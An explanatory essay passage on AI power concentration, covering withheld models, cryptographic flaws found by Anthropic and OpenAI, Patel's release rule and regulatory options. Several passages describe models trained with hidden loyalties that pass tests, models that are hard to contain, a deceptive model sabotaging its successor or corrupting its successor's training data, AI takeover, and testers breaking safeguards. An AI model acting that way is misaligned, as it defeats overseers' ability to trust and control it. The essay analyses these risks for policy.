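| Secret loyalty | Someone at a developer trains models to serve that person while passing every test, and the army or government then uses them | Audits for hidden loyalties, and buying critical systems from several suppliers |
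| Exclusive access | A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons | Sharing the best systems with several independent groups |

Withholding a model directly creates exclusive access. It also makes secret loyalties harder to find, because fewer outsiders examine the model. If a model with a secret loyalty helps train its successor, it could pass that loyalty on.

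The scenario depends on strong assumptions, including that AI will surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to take power. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows progress, according to a summary quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano mainly worries that the AI itself would take over, but people who controlled such a system would have the same abilities.

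The coup scenario also assumes that owners can control their models. Insiders told Axios in November that the most advanced unreleased models were difficult or impossible to contain. A model that disobeys its owner would be of little use in a coup, although it might be dangerous in other ways. So as developers get better at making models follow instructions, they reduce the danger from the models themselves but increase the danger from whoever gives the instructions.

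The plotters would also have to keep their plans from colleagues. More than two dozen people described the companies' internal debates to Axios, so executives can't rely on their employees' silence. The risk of leaks is a valuable protection for now, but it would weaken if AI replaced most of the employees.

Governments, like companies, could use exclusive access, and they already have some influence over who gets it. The Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and thought it smart and proactive, but outsiders can't tell whether officials held back dangerous models or ones they found inconvenient.

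### The secret weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had dangerous knowledge to withhold as well as dangerous models. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, the companies wrote that the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public. The flaws do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

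Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings on encryption flaws and tightened security around their most capable models. They will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they did not name any affected algorithm. They consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warned that this knowledge was becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult.

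Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a comment posted by Willison (2026), welcomed the prospect of a "massive new public cryptanalysis capability" because the world was then choosing new standards. The December findings concern cryptography already in use, so the companies had a much stronger reason to keep them secret.

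There are conflicting accounts of the government's role. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but did not know whether all the companies had complied. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

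OpenAI had set its own limits before then. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Faisal writes that Chen gave this instruction in mid-November and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". In their joint statement in December, the companies defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release but did not announce a pause. They argued that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

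Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography is strong because many people have openly tried to break it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on which products people buy.

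The case supports her. Two companies separately found weaknesses, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. VandeHei reports that Google had made similar progress, to a lesser extent. If three American laboratories got this far within months of one another, others may follow.

Such secrets can last for very different lengths of time. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, devised the system now called RSA, and academics in the United States reinvented it about four years later. But IBM's cryptographers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. They kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, and outsiders did not rediscover it until the late 1980s.

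Secrecy is therefore most useful when defenders need only a short time. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that a hostile group finds the flaws. The secret would have about an 81% chance of lasting seven months, but only a 16% chance of lasting five years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own vulnerable encryption over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Much of the internet will probably take longer. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they learn how to break the encryption.

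Until then, a few people hold knowledge that others can't check. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Independent cryptographers have no way to judge. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might have its own reasons to want a flaw kept secret.

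The companies are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. That protects the public, but it could stop independent researchers from using the best models to test that cryptography.

### Patel's release rule

Dwarkesh Patel proposes barring developers from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days. This would limit how far a company can get ahead using models that nobody else has. Patel offers the rule as an amendment to the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November.

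The rule would not force a company to release everything it trains. Developers could take as long as they needed to build safeguards, and they could block the public version from helping with biological weapons, cyberattacks or even advanced AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the version with more safeguards, was also on sale. Patel wants the rule to apply to the entire industry.

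Patel's central argument is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building the next model. He writes that if a company's monitoring can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, it can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the training data for their successors. He compares using such a model for research while withholding it from the public to leaving a dangerous dog at home with a baby.

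The rule would slow progress more than Amodei's, because the wait would start only at release. In the earlier example of a model that makes research three times as fast, a three-month wait delayed its successor from two months to four. If the company also needs two months to prepare the public launch, the successor takes more than five months.

Under Patel's rule, a company could use a model for its research only after the public had used it for three months. Rivals could learn from it, independent researchers could look for hidden flaws, and governments could see what was coming. Patel hopes this would prevent an extreme concentration of power and reduce the pressure to race.

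But the argument that public safety is the easier test has a weakness. A model that does exactly what its users ask can be dangerous in public yet quite safe with a small, monitored group of employees. A model that is very good at biology might be harmless when used by a team studying how to train AI. Conversely, a deceptive model might behave well with the public for 90 days and then sabotage its successor. AdamYedidia, who was largely persuaded by Patel's essay, doubted that a trouble-free period of public use would show that a model was safe for research.

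Patel's rule could also increase the pressure to release too early. At present, a company that delays a launch to improve its safeguards loses sales but can keep using the model for research. Under the rule, the delay would also postpone that research, which may be worth far more than the sales. Someone other than the company would therefore have to decide when the safeguards were good enough.

The rule also would not cover every way of gaining power from an unreleased model. A company could still use one for anything other than building a better model, including trading, hacking, drug design or political strategy. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models, so the rule would not have prevented the discovery or required the companies to share it. A broader rule could limit all internal use, but staff need to use a model to some extent to test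 it.

Foreign competitors are harder to deal with. Patel's exception for AI research is meant to stop adversaries from using American models to speed up their own work during the waiting period. The exception depends on safeguards that can resist determined attackers, and UK government testers got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in only six hours. An adversary who did the same could use the model for research while its developer was still waiting.

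### Who should set the pace?

Most of these proposals leave much of the work to the companies. In a September reply to Amodei's first essay on pacing, Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, argued that the industry should not be allowed to police itself. Karpf accepted that Amodei's fears were sincere, but thought they clearly came second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Each of Amodei's proposals also seemed to benefit Anthropic, and Anthropic could revise them if they got in its way.

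Karpf was especially sceptical of embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to bank supervisors. Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf argued that evaluators paid a fifth as much to analyse the same data alongside its employees would eventually apply to work there. If the AI industry's funders matched those salaries, the evaluators' independence would be doubtful. Karpf compared the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron while earning large fees from it.

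Anthropic's redactions in METR's report support part of this criticism, because the company commissioned the report and controlled what the public could read. Amodei's November plan would address another part by legally requiring evaluators. But such a law wouldn't by itself determine who pays the evaluators or whether they can publish their findings.

Even well-designed rules could entrench the companies already ahead. Suppose evaluators, audits and extra security cost every developer $100 million a year. Anthropic would spend about 0.15% of its revenue on them, based on its third-quarter rate, while a challenger with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 20%. Exempting small companies helps until they are nearly big enough to compete with the leaders, which is when competition from them would matter most. Korinek and Vipra describe the same advantage of scale, and safety would add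 another fixed cost.

Charging companies in proportion to their revenue, or paying evaluators from public funds, would reduce the problem. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said the agency could enforce rules and hold AI companies liable for harm much more aggressively. Regulators would not need the industry's help to design that kind of enforcement, and liability costs the most for the companies that do the most harm.

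### Is rivalry a good check on power?

Competition can prevent any one company from becoming too powerful, but in the 2013 model of an AI race, a close rival also makes the leader less careful. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, warn that a leader could seize power most easily if it were far ahead of everyone else. People who disagree about how much competition is best often disagree about which of these dangers is greater.

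| Arrangement | What limits the abuse of power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several close competitors | None has a decisive advantage, and each can expose the others | They may take less care, or all keep the same secrets |
| Open-weight models | Anyone can study and run a capable model | Nobody can recall a dangerous one |
| One supervised leader | A regulator checks a company that has time to be careful | The regulator depends on the company for information |
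| Public control | Elections, courts and legislatures | Whoever controls the government may control the AI |

The cryptography case gives some reason to want several competitors. If only one company had found the weaknesses, it could have kept them secret and used them with little fear of discovery. When two or three companies are close behind one another, each has to assume that a rival might find and report the same flaws. But competition did not lead to openness in this case, because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with each other and the government on what to disclose. The White House Accord may also encourage companies to make more of these decisions together.

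Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy critical AI systems from several suppliers. That advice depends on this kind of competition, because a second supplier's model could check the first for hidden loyalties only if it was nearly as capable. Companies whose released models are similar may have unreleased models that differ widely in capability, so governments can't tell from published test scores whether they have this protection.

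Open-weight models spread power more widely because anyone can download them for free, but those with more chips can still do more with them. A university with a thousand chips can run the same model as a company with a million, but only about a thousandth as many copies. Outsiders can therefore use an open model to learn what AI can do without becoming equal to its largest users. In the cryptography case, an open-weight model that could find the same flaws would also have let attackers find them before defenders had finished fixing them.

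A single supervised leader would not have to rush to stay ahead of domestic rivals. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar et al., Forethought, 2024) concludes that merging Western efforts into one project is probably a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power. A merger might also push China to race harder. Supervision would have to be strong enough to make up for the lack of rivals, and a supervisor without a comparable AI system of its own might not understand what it was supervising.

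Public control could mean regulation or ownership. Vipra and Korinek suggested in 2023 that governments should keep the market open to new entrants where they can, and otherwise regulate dominant AI developers much like public utilities, with standards for safety, reliability and fair access. A government could also take control away from unelected executives by owning the most capable systems itself, but one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe is a head of state with an AI workforce that can't refuse orders.

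The NSA's secret reviews give officials power over unreleased models, and the public has little control over how they use it. A published law could require the agency to give its reasons to Congress and let a company challenge them in court, even if some of the evidence stayed secret.
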